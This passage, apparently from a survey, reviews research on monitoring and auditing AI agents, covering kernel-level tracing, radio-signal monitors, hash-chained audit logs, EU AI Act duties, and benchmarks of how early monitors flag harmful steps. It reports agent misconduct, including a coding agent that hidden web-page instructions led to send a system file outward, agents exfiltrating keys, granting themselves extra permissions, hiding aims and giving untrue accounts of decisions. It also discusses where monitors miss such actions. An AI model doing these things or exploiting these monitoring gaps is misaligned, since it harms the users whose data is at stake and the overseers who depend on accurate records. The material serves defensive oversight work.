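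There is less evidence about how well AgentSight finds problems. The AgentSight paper describes three cases. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The monitor recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the model analysing them flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the other two cases, AgentSight revealed an agent repeating a failed search and six agents delaying one another over shared files. The paper gives no recall or false-alarm rate, so a company could not predict how many alarms its staff would have to review.

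### When the effect comes later

AgentSight's clues are of little use if the effect occurs hours later in a program that the agent did not start. For example, the clean-up script might save the deleted customer numbers in a file, and that night the company's newsletter program might read the file and remove those customers, including Andreas Keller, from its mailing list.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents an eBPF monitor for such cases. The monitor marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by four rules. A new process inherits the mark from the process that started it, a file receives it when a marked process writes to it, a process receives it by reading a marked file, and a parent process receives it when a marked child process ends. In the example, the newsletter program would receive the mark when it opened the file. The monitor does not read the exchange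 with the model, so it would show the connection but not the reason for it.

In the main test, a prepared script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. Cui and colleagues ran this test 30 times for each combination of two monitor versions and two types of computer. They inspected the resulting graphs by hand and found the complete chain in all 120 runs. They also traced the same task with Langfuse, a platform that collects traces from inside AI applications. Langfuse recorded the prompts and model calls, which Agent-Warden does not, but its trace did not continue through the file to the unrelated program. They attribute this gap to where they had installed the tracing, because Langfuse can connect programs that pass on a trace identity.

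In a separate speed test with 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and handling files, the monitor added between 0.2% and 3.5% overhead. The lowest figure had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so the true overhead on that computer may have been close to zero.

All 120 runs used the same prepared task, so they show that the mechanism is repeatable but not how many connections it would miss in ordinary work. The mechanism may also indicate false connections, because a parent process receives the mark when a child process ends, even if the parent never uses the child's result. The marks on files disappear when the computer restarts, and sometimes when it runs short of memory. AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, uses similar labels and adds the text of the model exchange, increasing running time by 4.5–8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels connect unrelated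 events or miss related ones.

### Comparing the records with the expected process

The agent's trace, the kernel's record and the database log may contradict each other, or all three may lack an event that should have happened. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a way to handle both problems. Intrusion-detection systems traditionally look for attacks on computers and networks. In Brömme's version, the organisation lists in advance what should happen in an agent's task and which source must confirm each item, and the system compares the evidence with that list.

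Each item that is due then receives one of four states. The mail-order company might have these expectations for a bulk deletion:

| Expectation | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| A backup finishes before the deletion | The backup server confirms it | Observed |
| The manager approves the deletion | The approval system was working but has no entry | Unobserved |
| The agent deletes at most 250 records | The database reports 1,200 deletions | Violated |
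| The agent connects only to the company's own servers | The network log has a gap | Unknown |

Brömme also defines a match ratio, the number of observed items divided by the number of items due, which here is 1/4 or 25%. He presents it as a limited signal, not a measure of whether the record is complete or correct. An event marked "unobserved" may still have happened, since the manager may have given her approval by telephone. The state "unknown" keeps the company from mistaking a broken log for evidence of good or bad behaviour.

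If the agent's trace showed the manager's approval but the approval system had no record of it, the method would report the conflict separately. Unless the company had a rule about which source to believe, the approval would count as unknown. The comparison is most useful if the sources can fail independently. Two logs that both copy the agent's report are not independent, even if the company keeps them on different servers. Tamper-evident storage does not help with this, because it can reveal later changes to an entry but not whether the entry was true when it was written.

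The proposal is a conceptual draft from September 2026, with no working system or detection results. Its usefulness would depend on the list of expectations and on having a source that can confirm each one.

### Radio receivers next to the computer

Someone with full control of a computer may be able to falsify or suppress any record made on it. In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to monitor an agent without using the computer's software. Processors and memory chips give off weak radio signals that vary with their work. The researchers placed two radio receivers about two centimetres from a laptop and trained a classifier to distinguish the signals of ordinary agent tasks from those of attacks.

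The main data set has 12,232 recordings, covering 16 kinds of harmless task and 22 kinds of attack. In a test on 11,800 of them, the classifier detected all 1,650 attacks and raised false alarms on 1.16% of the 10,150 harmless recordings, or about 118. About 93% of its alarms were correct. That share would fall below 1% if attacks were as rare as in the earlier example, where ten actions in 100,000 were harmful.

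Gan and colleagues later found that one of their two radio frequencies had partly picked up the processor's automatic speed changes instead of the work itself. They selected new frequencies by measurement and collected new recordings. On these, the classifier detected 90.3% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of the recordings without an attack, for an overall accuracy of 88.3%. These figures imply that about 90% of the recordings contained attacks, so flagging every recording would have been slightly more accurate.

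The receivers also provide little detail. The classifier scored 0.146 at identifying which of 16 harmless tasks was running, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall. With only three possible tasks, it scored 0.894. Like a kernel recorder, this method would probably not distinguish a correct clean-up script from the faulty one.

The system needs recalibration for a new device or a different day, and its radio features carried about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the task. The researchers also used event records from the agent's software to locate the working period in each recording, so they have not yet tested a fully independent monitor. The classifier takes only 18 milliseconds to judge a recording, but the recording has to be made first, and the attack recordings last 20 seconds.

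### Comparison by layer

No published study appears to have tested an embedded and a remote monitor on the same agent runs to compare how many harmful actions each one catches and how soon. The test of Agent-Warden and Langfuse comes closest, but it compares only which events appear in the two records. The overhead figures can't be compared fairly because they come from different tasks on different computers. Still, most of the systems tested on agent work slowed it by less than 5%, which suggests that overhead is seldom a reason to choose one position over another.

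The table combines the separate tests with what follows from each system's position. The times refer to the mail-order example.

| Layer | What it sees | What it misses | How soon | Can the agent's own faults affect the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program, with OpenTelemetry | The request, the model's available text, tool calls and their results | Actions inside scripts, and changes to a command on its way to the shell | The rule and the script before any deletion; the result after six minutes | Yes. The program may leave out steps or crash before it sends them |
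| Model provider | The text the program sends and the model's replies | Effects that nobody reports back to the model | The rule as the model writes it; the result with the next request | Yes. The program decides what to send |
| Kernel, with eBPF | Processes and files and, in some systems, network connections | The reason for an action, and the contents of encrypted connections | The start of the script at once, then each event as it happens | Less easily. The agent does not write the record, but a burst of activity can cause losses |
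| Kernel and model exchange, with AgentSight | The model's text and the system events linked to it | Later effects in programs the agent did not start | The rule as the reply arrives; the risk assessment after further analysis | Less easily. The system may still link an action to the wrong reply |
| Database | Each statement and the account that sent it | The reason, and possibly which customers the statement affected | Each of the twelve deletions as it arrives | Not directly, although a shared account can hide who acted |
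| Radio receivers, with ClawGuard | Patterns of processor and memory activity | Commands, files and reasons | After a recording of several seconds | Not through software, but different actions can produce similar signals |
| Several sources, with Brömme's method | Missing steps, broken rules and conflicts between records | Anything that no source records or no rule covers | When an expected step is due and its evidence has arrived | Only through sources that rely on the agent's own report |

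## Audit logs: contents, protection and legal requirements

When Andreas Keller rings eleven weeks after the clean-up, the person who handles his complaint may never have heard of the agent. She depends on the audit log, a record that a company keeps so that someone can later establish what happened and who was responsible. The company's tracing software, the kernel and the database can all contribute entries. The company has to decide which details to keep, how to protect them against later changes and how long to store them, though EU law will set some of these requirements for some agents.

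### What a stranger needs to know

To reconstruct a run they did not watch, investigators need to know who delegated the task and under what authority, what the agent read, which tools it called with which parameters, what results came back, who approved which actions, and which other agents took part. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a collection of design patterns for agent software, adds to this list the agent's reasoning and a link from each action to the request that triggered it.

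In the mail-order example, the entry for the tool call that ran the script might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run and entry | Run 812, entry 5 |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 14:02:50 to 14:08:50 |
| Delegated by | The customer-service manager, in her request at 14:02 (entry 1) |
| Authority | Permission from the IT department to change and delete customer records until 30 June |
| Agent | Clean-up agent, version 3.2, with the name and version of its model |
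| Input | The manager's request and fifty customer rows (entries 1 and 3) |
| Tool call | Run `remove_duplicates.py` on the table `customers`, with a copy of the script |
| Approval | None; the agent's permissions did not call for one |
| Result | The script reported 1,200 deleted rows |
| Other agents | None |

An investigator can trace this entry back to the manager's request and the IT department's permission. If an old backup survives, she can also run the copied script on it to get the list of 1,200 customers. If the entry gave only the script's file name, she could not do this once somebody had edited the file.

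The word "None" in the approval field records that nobody approved the deletion, whereas an empty field could also mean that the software does not record approvals.

If the agent had passed the work to another agent, the entry would also need the second agent's run number and the permissions it received. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but not A's request or the choice of the add-on, so an investigator could trace the call back only to B.

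Many logs hold much less than the sample entry. Yu's pattern calls for logging the parameters of every tool call, but Yu's own example program records only the time, the session, the function name and any error. A fuller log creates a privacy problem, because it holds a second copy of the fifty customer rows, which are personal data. Nian and colleagues suggest redacting the text, encrypting it or storing hashes in its place, but they have not established which method leaves enough detail for an audit.

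### A chain of three entries

Someone could also edit the log during those eleven weeks. An employee who fears blame might make the run look harmless by changing the recorded number of deleted rows from 1,200 to 900, the number of true duplicates.

A hash chain makes such a change detectable. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to calculate by hand. A toy function that shows the principle multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

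| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | The agent reads 50 rows | 10 × 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 |
| 2 | The script deletes 1,200 rows | 10 × 50 + 1,200 = 1,700 | 51 |
| 3 | The agent reports 1,200 duplicates | 10 × 51 + 1,200 = 1,710 | 61 |

Suppose the employee changes entry 2 to 900. Anyone who recalculates its hash gets 10 × 50 + 900 = 1,400, which leaves a remainder of 42. The recorded hash is 51, so the check on entry 2 fails. If he replaces the 51 with 42, the check on entry 3 fails instead, because 10 × 42 + 1,200 = 1,620 leaves a remainder of 68 and the recorded hash is 61. He has to replace that hash too, and every hash after it in a longer log.

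If he replaces them all, the chain is consistent again. He can then be caught only with something he could not alter, such as the copy of the final hash, 61, that the company sent to its auditor on the evening of the run. The toy function also makes it easy to change an entry without changing its hash, since 1,103 deleted rows would give the same hash as 1,200. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

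Digital signatures are another safeguard. The logging software signs each entry or batch with a secret key, and outsiders can verify the signature without trusting the system that wrote the log. However, anyone who holds the key can still sign a false version.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by these protections. Level 0 has none. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't linked by hashes. Level 2 adds the hash chain, and level 3 adds the signatures. A company can't reach level 3 retroactively, because a signature it adds in August shows only that the log hasn't changed since then.

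The chain covers only what the software wrote down. If the agent's program had crashed before it recorded the deletion, the final report would have come right after entry 1, with a hash of 51, and every check would have passed. Someone can also cut entries off the end without breaking the links between the rest, which is another reason to keep the final hash elsewhere. The checks would also pass if a shell command reached the computer in a different form from the one the agent requested.

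An investigator who finds no approval in the log can't be sure that there was none. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software could mark the start and end of each phase of a run, so that a missing phase leaves a visible gap, but they treat this as an open problem. If the program failed before writing the first marker, there would be no visible gap.

### Five properties of an auditable agent

Protection against tampering is one of five properties that Nian and colleagues consider necessary for a defensible audit. They start from the verdict an auditor should be able to give, which covers what the action was, its context, whether it complied with the rules, which person or component was responsible, and whether the evidence is sound. Each part of the verdict needs its own property, and each property has two measures.

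| Property | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details it holds about them |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the log; total size of the gaps |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules the log can settle; time until it can settle a violation |
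| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person who started the task; average length of the chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Protection level from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

A log can score well on one measure of a property and badly on the other. Suppose the mail-order company's log lists all four of the agent's tool calls but gives only the tool's name and the time for each, which are two of the five details needed for a reconstruction. The log then covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the details. The result also depends on which actions the company counts as relevant. If it includes the script's twelve delete statements, none of which are in the log, coverage of actions falls to 4 of 16, or 25%.

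Lifecycle coverage means that the log records retries, refusals and approvals as well as successful actions. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email, but only after a rule blocked its first attempt and a person approved a modified version. If the log omits the block and the approval, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied with the rule or found a way around it.

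Checking a log against a policy may show that the agent followed a rule, that it broke the rule, or neither. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and no entry that could supply the field contains it, the log can't be used to determine whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a company that requires approval for bulk deletions but doesn't record approvals can't check whether any bulk deletion complied, however many it logs.

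The proof applies only to rules that a program can check mechanically, which excludes a rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

The time measure runs from the violation until the log contains enough to prove it, whereas detection delay runs until someone notices the violation. If the company had a limit of 250 deletions, the database log would contain that proof almost at once, even if nobody opened the log until Keller rang. Nian and colleagues use the time measure to describe a system, not to decide whether it is auditable, so a system can pass their test however late anyone notices a problem.

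The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. This follows partly from its definitions, because it defines accountability as an auditor's ability to reach the verdict from the log alone. In practice, an investigator can also question employees, compare backups or phone the customer. The definition also lets each company set its own minimum scores, and the paper gives no guidance on how high they should be.

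### How far existing systems go

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier proposals and tools, including safety benchmarks, programs that block agents' actions, and Chan and colleagues' work on visibility. None covered all five properties. Evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the weakest, and only two approaches protected their records against tampering at all. One of these uses hash-chained logs for events in a model's life, such as the start of fine-tuning, so it would not record an agent's tool calls.

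The comparison rates each work by what its paper specifies, and the commercial systems that companies run may be better or worse. To get closer to real software, the researchers scanned six open-source agent projects for security faults and found 617, of which 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that software with such faults is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, and the count may be too high, because when they scanned the personal assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the same scanner, an automatic filter classified 90% of the 680 findings as probable false alarms.

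The researchers also tested whether an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage when the logs are missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, which someone with the key can later use to identify the agent. With four to six agents, it assigned about 82–87% of the text correctly. After the researchers stripped out all the agents' identifiers, it assigned 22–24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method can identify authorship but cannot show whether an agent had permission for what it did.

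### What a check before execution adds

The paper's speed measurements come from Aegis, a pre-execution check by some of the same researchers. Aegis intercepts each tool call, looks for signs of danger, compares it with the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of its decisions.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, a job of 800 actions would take about seven seconds longer, plus the time a person needs to decide on any held calls.

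Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so the result is weak evidence that Aegis would stop an attacker who studies the system. The false alarms are probably the greater burden. At the same rate, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would get about 1,200 false alarms daily, which would take 60 hours to review at three minutes each. All of the paper's evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit on a working system.

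### Blocking and auditing

Nian and colleagues argue that a company that blocks harmful actions still needs logs, because someone has to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one and find out who overrode a block. A company with a limited budget might prefer to spend it on blocking, since a log can't repair damage, but they add that the company doesn't have to choose, because a program like Aegis produces the evidence while it blocks actions.

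The mail-order run supports the first part of this reply. The deletion broke no company rule, so a blocking program would have allowed it, and the company would have needed a record to explain later what had happened to Keller's account. The argument is weaker for an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger. A log would identify the recipient, which would help the company warn its customers, but a block would keep the list private. If the company could have only one for outgoing email, the block would be more useful.

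Blocking produces only part of the evidence. A program that intercepts tool calls records only what passes through it, which does not include the script's twelve delete statements. If the program misjudges a call, its record will contain the same error, and if it misses a call, it neither blocks nor logs it. An independent log at the database would still record the deletions. At a few milliseconds per call, there is little reason to have automatic blocking without a log, but the blocking program's log should not be the only one.

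Auditability is one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents that came out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Others include traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. The experts involved consider some of the principles much easier to put into practice than others, and think systems of several agents need further research. They also conclude that no single party can make agents trustworthy, because developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility. The sample log entry illustrates this, since the IT department, the agent's developer and the database owner would each have to supply part of it.

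### The EU AI Act

The principles from Singapore are not binding. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets binding rules on logs and oversight, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

The Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal position depends on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The mail-order company's clean-up agent would probably not be high-risk, so the following rules would not have helped Keller.

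The Act divides the duties between the deployer and the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. This is often a different company from the one that supplies the model. The main rules, as adopted in 2024, are these:

| Article | Who has the duty | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
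| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, suspend it if a risk appears, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

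Companies were originally due to comply with most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval to a postponement in June 2026. The obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs more than their contents. The logs should help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It does not mention the parameters of tool calls, approvals or hash chains, so a company could comply with a log that contains much less than the sample entry. Technical standards may fill the gap. According to Nannini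 and colleagues, the European standards bodies are drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, which they plan to complete at the end of 2026.

Six months would be long enough for a complaint like Keller's, but it may be too short for a recruiting agent whose bias emerges over several years of decisions. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, so a cautious deployer would keep the recruiting agent's logs for longer.

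Legal scholars disagree about how much the oversight rules require. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap, because Article 14 requires the provider to design oversight measures but Article 26 does not clearly require the deployer to implement them. They regard the deployer's monitoring duty as little more than passive observation. They also doubt that Article 14 suits agents, because it depends on people being able to follow the system's behaviour as it happens and stop it safely.

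Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, emphasise that the duty to suspend a system is absolute once the deployer has reason to think there may be a risk. Both readings share a weakness, because the strictest duty begins only after the deployer has seen a sign of trouble, and a deployer who rarely checks will see it late.

### Reporting quickly and noticing early

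The time limits in Article 73 do not solve this problem, because they start only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The usual limit is 15 days. It falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement widespread across the EU. The provider must report sooner if it has already established that its system probably caused the harm.

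Suppose a recruiting agent starts rejecting applicants unlawfully on 1 March 2028 and the company finds out on 1 September. If the company reports the incident by 16 September, it has met the 15-day limit, even though the agent discriminated for 184 days. The company may have broken other rules, for instance if the provider's instructions required a weekly check of the results and nobody did it. But the monitoring duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not specify how long a company may take to notice a problem.

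A company that notices an incident may still struggle to find its cause. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that harm from an agent can result from a combination of the model, the tools and the way the deployer set them up, and that the relevant data may be spread among several firms. Tool suppliers often have no duties of their own under the Act, so access to their logs depends on contracts. A provider must investigate a serious incident, but the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings.

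A company may have a reason to avoid finding problems with its agents. Reed and colleagues argue that thorough monitoring creates evidence against the company that does it. A company that barely monitors its agents can plausibly claim ignorance, but one that finds a problem has to act. Several regulators may also use the same finding. For example, if a bank discovers bias through monitoring that its financial regulator required, the discovery may also show a breach of data protection law and trigger duties under the AI Act.

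This incentive is limited under data protection law, which makes a company responsible for the result whether or not it knew what its system was doing. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority, whose system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument. Britain's data protection regulator also considers self-reporting when it decides how to respond to a breach. A company benefits more from not knowing where its duty is only to take reasonable care.

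### Irreversible actions and the cost of live oversight

Reed and colleagues believe that supervision after the event no longer works for autonomous AI, because it assumes that a company can explain what went wrong and prevent it from happening again. They argue that an agent's account of its own decision may be untrue, and that it is hard to predict from one breach whether the agent will behave the same way again. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a company can reverse an agent's work only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there is none.

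Reviewing logs after such a loss can help to prevent another. Comparing thousands of runs can expose a recurring fault that may not be clear from a single breach, as it did with the shell commands that changed on their way to Windows computers.

Reed and colleagues propose real-time oversight, with reviewers given live access to logs, test results and documentation, and perhaps the authority to suspend the system. Even this is not enough for irreversible actions, since a reviewer who watches an agent email out the customer list can't get it back. The company needs to check each email before it is sent, or prevent the agent from sending email at all. They come closer to this when they discuss data protection, where they want companies to set technical limits on what an agent can decide as well as review its decisions.

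The main objection to live oversight is that it can take as much effort as delegation saves. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it can undermine agents' main advantage, which is that they work by themselves. In the earlier example, approving all 800 actions of a 40-minute job at three minutes each took 40 hours. Reed and colleagues accept that people can't do this work alone and expect other AI systems to do most of it. They cite a 2026 review that recommended such a system to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms.

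The objection is much weaker if people approve only the irreversible actions and a program checks the rest. If ten of the 800 actions are irreversible, the approvals take half an hour and the automatic checks take a few seconds. The job then takes about 70 minutes instead of 40, and the employee is free for most of that time.

This division of labour depends on checks that can recognise a harmful action. A program can easily check whether a deletion has the necessary approval or exceeds a limit. Judging whether an email would let a stranger identify a customer requires understanding what the email means, and Nian and colleagues list this among the problems that researchers have yet to solve. A human reviewer may do no better in three minutes. If the agent had asked the manager to approve deleting Andreas Keller's record, she would have seen two entries with the same surname, initial and address,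 and might well have agreed.

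## Experiments on how early automated monitors raise the alarm

An automated monitor can prevent harm only if it detects a harmful action in time. Most tests of monitors record only whether the monitor flagged a run, not when.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also scores how early a monitor raises the alarm. It contains 9,429 trajectories of coding agents, and each harmful one is labeled with its first harmful step. The six kinds of harm include copying secret keys to an outside server, destroying data and installing a hidden way back into a computer. Language models wrote the trajectories from 127 incident patterns, pairing each harmful trajectory with a harmless one for the same task. A monitor reads a trajectory one step at a time and judges each action before the agent carries it out. It can't see later steps, and only its first alarm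 counts.

### Two measures of timing

The Early Intervention Rate, or early rate, is the share of detected harmful runs in which the alarm comes at the first harmful step or shortly afterwards. Felicia and colleagues allow three further steps. The Intervention Gap is the average number of steps between the first harmful step and the alarm. If s is the first harmful step and d is the step of the first alarm, the formulas are:

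- early rate = (harmful runs with s ≤ d ≤ s + 3) / (harmful runs with any alarm)
- gap = average of (d − s) over the harmful runs with any alarm

Suppose a monitor watches five harmful runs of 20 steps each, and the agent's first harmful action is always at step 9. An alarm counts as early if it comes at step 9, 10, 11 or 12.

| Run | First alarm | Gap | Early? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | Step 4 | −5 | No, too soon |
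| B | Step 9 | 0 | Yes |
| C | Step 11 | 2 | Yes |
| D | Step 17 | 8 | No, too late |
| E | None | – | – |

Two of the four alarms are early, so the early rate is 0.5. The average gap is (−5 + 0 + 2 + 8)/4, or 1.25 steps. This average makes the monitor look fast only because the alarm that came 5 steps too soon partly cancels the one that came 8 steps too late.

The early rate leaves out run E, which the monitor never flagged. A monitor that flagged only one harmful run in a hundred, but at the right step, would have a perfect early rate of 1.0. Multiplying the early rate by recall accounts for missed runs. Here the early rate is 0.5 and recall is 4 of 5, or 0.8, so the monitor flagged 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all harmful runs in time.

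The alarm in run A earns no credit, although stopping the agent at step 4 would have prevented the harm. The agent had done nothing wrong by then, and a monitor that fires at that point would probably also stop harmless runs that begin the same way. If such alarms counted, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging the first step of every run. However, the rule is so strict that a second alarm at step 9 would also earn nothing, although a person who had dismissed the first might well act on the second.

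### Results for four kinds of monitor

The main test used 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs, based on incident patterns that were not used to develop the monitors. The products in the fourth column below are calculated from the reported figures.

| Monitor | Recall | Early rate | Early rate × recall | Average gap | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 0.23 | 0.20 | −5.0 | 78% |
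| 23 kinds of behavioural limit | 24% | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.3 | 25% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 0.89 | 0.85 | −0.4 | 6% |
| Text patterns, then the language model for unclear steps | 76% | 0.40 | 0.30 | −2.7 | 44% |

The text patterns flagged 93 of the 108 harmful runs, but only about 21 of them in time. More than three-quarters of the alarms came before the agent had done anything harmful. Felicia and colleagues calculate that a monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an early rate of 0.24, so the patterns' 0.23 is no better than chance. They attribute this to the patterns matching code that is also common in harmless work. A command that deletes files, for example, may clear a temporary folder or destroy a customer list.

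They conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. The evidence supports this for a broad set of rules, but a narrow rule can behave differently. For example, the mail-order example's limit of 250 deletions in five minutes doesn't fire on ordinary code earlier in the run.

The combined monitor saved money by letting a simple check go first, but it flagged far fewer harmful runs in time. The patterns settled 74% of the steps, and the language model judged only the rest. At the reported price of 30 cents per 1,000 steps, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would pay $30 a day to have the model judge everything, and about $8 with the combination. If the benchmark's figures held there, the combination would save the company about $22 a day but lower the share of harmful runs flagged in time from 85% to 30%.

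Two models that cost more to run than GPT-4.1-mini flagged hardly any more of the harmful runs in time. OpenAI's o4-mini had a higher early rate (0.97) but lower recall (88%), so it too flagged about 85% of harmful runs in time, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.9%. Claude Opus 4 flagged 86% in time, at 50 times the price of GPT-4.1-mini.

The early rate also varied with the kind of harm. When GPT-4.1-mini detected data destruction, its alarm was always early. Its early rate was 0.78 for data theft and 0.72 for agents that gave themselves extra permissions, which can look like routine maintenance.

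### Weaknesses of the benchmark

The language model did much worse on a second, larger set of 1,278 runs. Its recall fell from 95% to 62% and its early rate from 0.89 to 0.59. Its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 36%, compared with 19% for the text patterns on the same set. Felicia and colleagues prefer the smaller set because the harmless runs in the larger one came from the same templates as the patterns, which made them too easy for the patterns and too hard for the model. That may explain the false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the model missed so many more harmful runs. If 8.1% of runs are harmful, as in the benchmark's largest collection, about 60% of the model's alarms would be correct at the rates from the smaller set, and about 13% at the rates from the larger one.

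The figure for random timing is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, runs are equally likely to have any length from 3 to 20 steps, and the first harmful step is equally likely to be anywhere from the second step to the next-to-last. Under those conditions, random timing would give an early rate of about 0.37 instead of 0.24. Unless the runs in the main test were unusually long, the text patterns did worse than chance.

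Felicia and colleagues justify the three-step window by saying that a person or an automatic switch can typically stop an agent in that time. They cite a 2009 article on checking programs while they run and Axelsson's 2000 survey of intrusion detection. Both sources are too old to include measurements of how quickly anyone responds to an AI agent. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute completes three steps in nine seconds, which is enough time for an automatic stop but not for a person who needs ten minutes. The window is also too long for some harms. If the first harmful step deletes the only copy of a database, an alarm one step later counts as early even though it comes too late to prevent the loss.

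The scores depend heavily on the window. On the larger set, the language model's early rate was 0.34 with a window of one step, 0.59 with three and 0.91 with ten. The model stayed ahead of the other monitors at every window, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rate.

The runs are artificial, written on instruction by GPT-4o and Claude 3, both from 2024. For each harmful run, the instruction specified the violation and the step at which it should begin. Real failures may not have a clear beginning. The mail-order agent's mistake appeared in its reasoning at step 2, but the agent deleted nothing until step 4. Each step in the benchmark also comes with a short written reason, which may make the violation easier to spot than in the work of an agent that hides its aim.

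Even the longest runs have only 20 steps, whereas an agent at work may take hundreds. On the larger set, the language model's early rate was 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. It did best when it received only the previous five steps, and its early rate fell from 0.59 to 0.55 when it received the whole history.

The labels may also be less certain than they appear. According to the main text, four annotators reviewed every trajectory, but according to the appendix, four of the researchers reviewed only the disputed trajectories and 20% of the rest.

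### Alarms before the harmful step

StepShield treats every alarm before the first harmful step as a mistake. Sometimes, though, an agent shows signs of trouble before it does any harm. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, therefore mark three points in each unsafe run:

- the signal, the first step at which the risk is visible
- the boundary, the first step that breaks the rules
- the last preventable step, after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm

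In the mail-order example, the signal is the faulty matching rule in the agent's reasoning, and the boundary is the request to run the script. If the monitor can act only on the agent's tool calls, that request is also the last preventable step.

Gu and colleagues trained a monitor, also called StepSafe, by rewarding it for letting the agent continue before the signal, asking a question between the signal and the boundary, and stopping the agent at any point from the boundary to the last preventable step. A question after the signal disrupts the task less than a stop does. The manager could have answered a question about the Kellers without ending the clean-up.

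Training a monitor to catch violations can make it stop too much harmless work. To counter this, the monitor used its own false alarms to write rules for when an apparent violation is harmless. A rule was kept only if it cleared at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the matching real violations. The table shows how this training changed the timing of alarms on unsafe runs for the smaller of the monitor's two versions.

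| First alarm | Without these explanations | With them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two or more steps before the last preventable step | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| One step before it | 30.0% | 29.4% |
| At the last preventable step | 26.9% | 29.7% |
| Later or never | 20.2% | 21.3% |

The explanations moved some alarms closer to the harm but caused slightly more misses. The share of harmless runs with no alarm rose from 79% to 80%. In about half of all unsafe runs, the first alarm still came before the last preventable step, but Gu and colleagues count an alarm one step early as timely because it blocks at most one harmless action.

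They argue against trusting earlier alarms. For training, they produced 512 pairs of runs that are identical up to the boundary, after which one run breaks the rules and the other doesn't, perhaps because the recipient of a message is authorised. Any alarm on the shared steps would also stop the run that breaks no rules. The argument is convincing when the agent's next action is still open, but it doesn't apply when the plan is already wrong. For example, a reader who knew the customers could have objected to the mail-order agent's rule two steps before the deletion.

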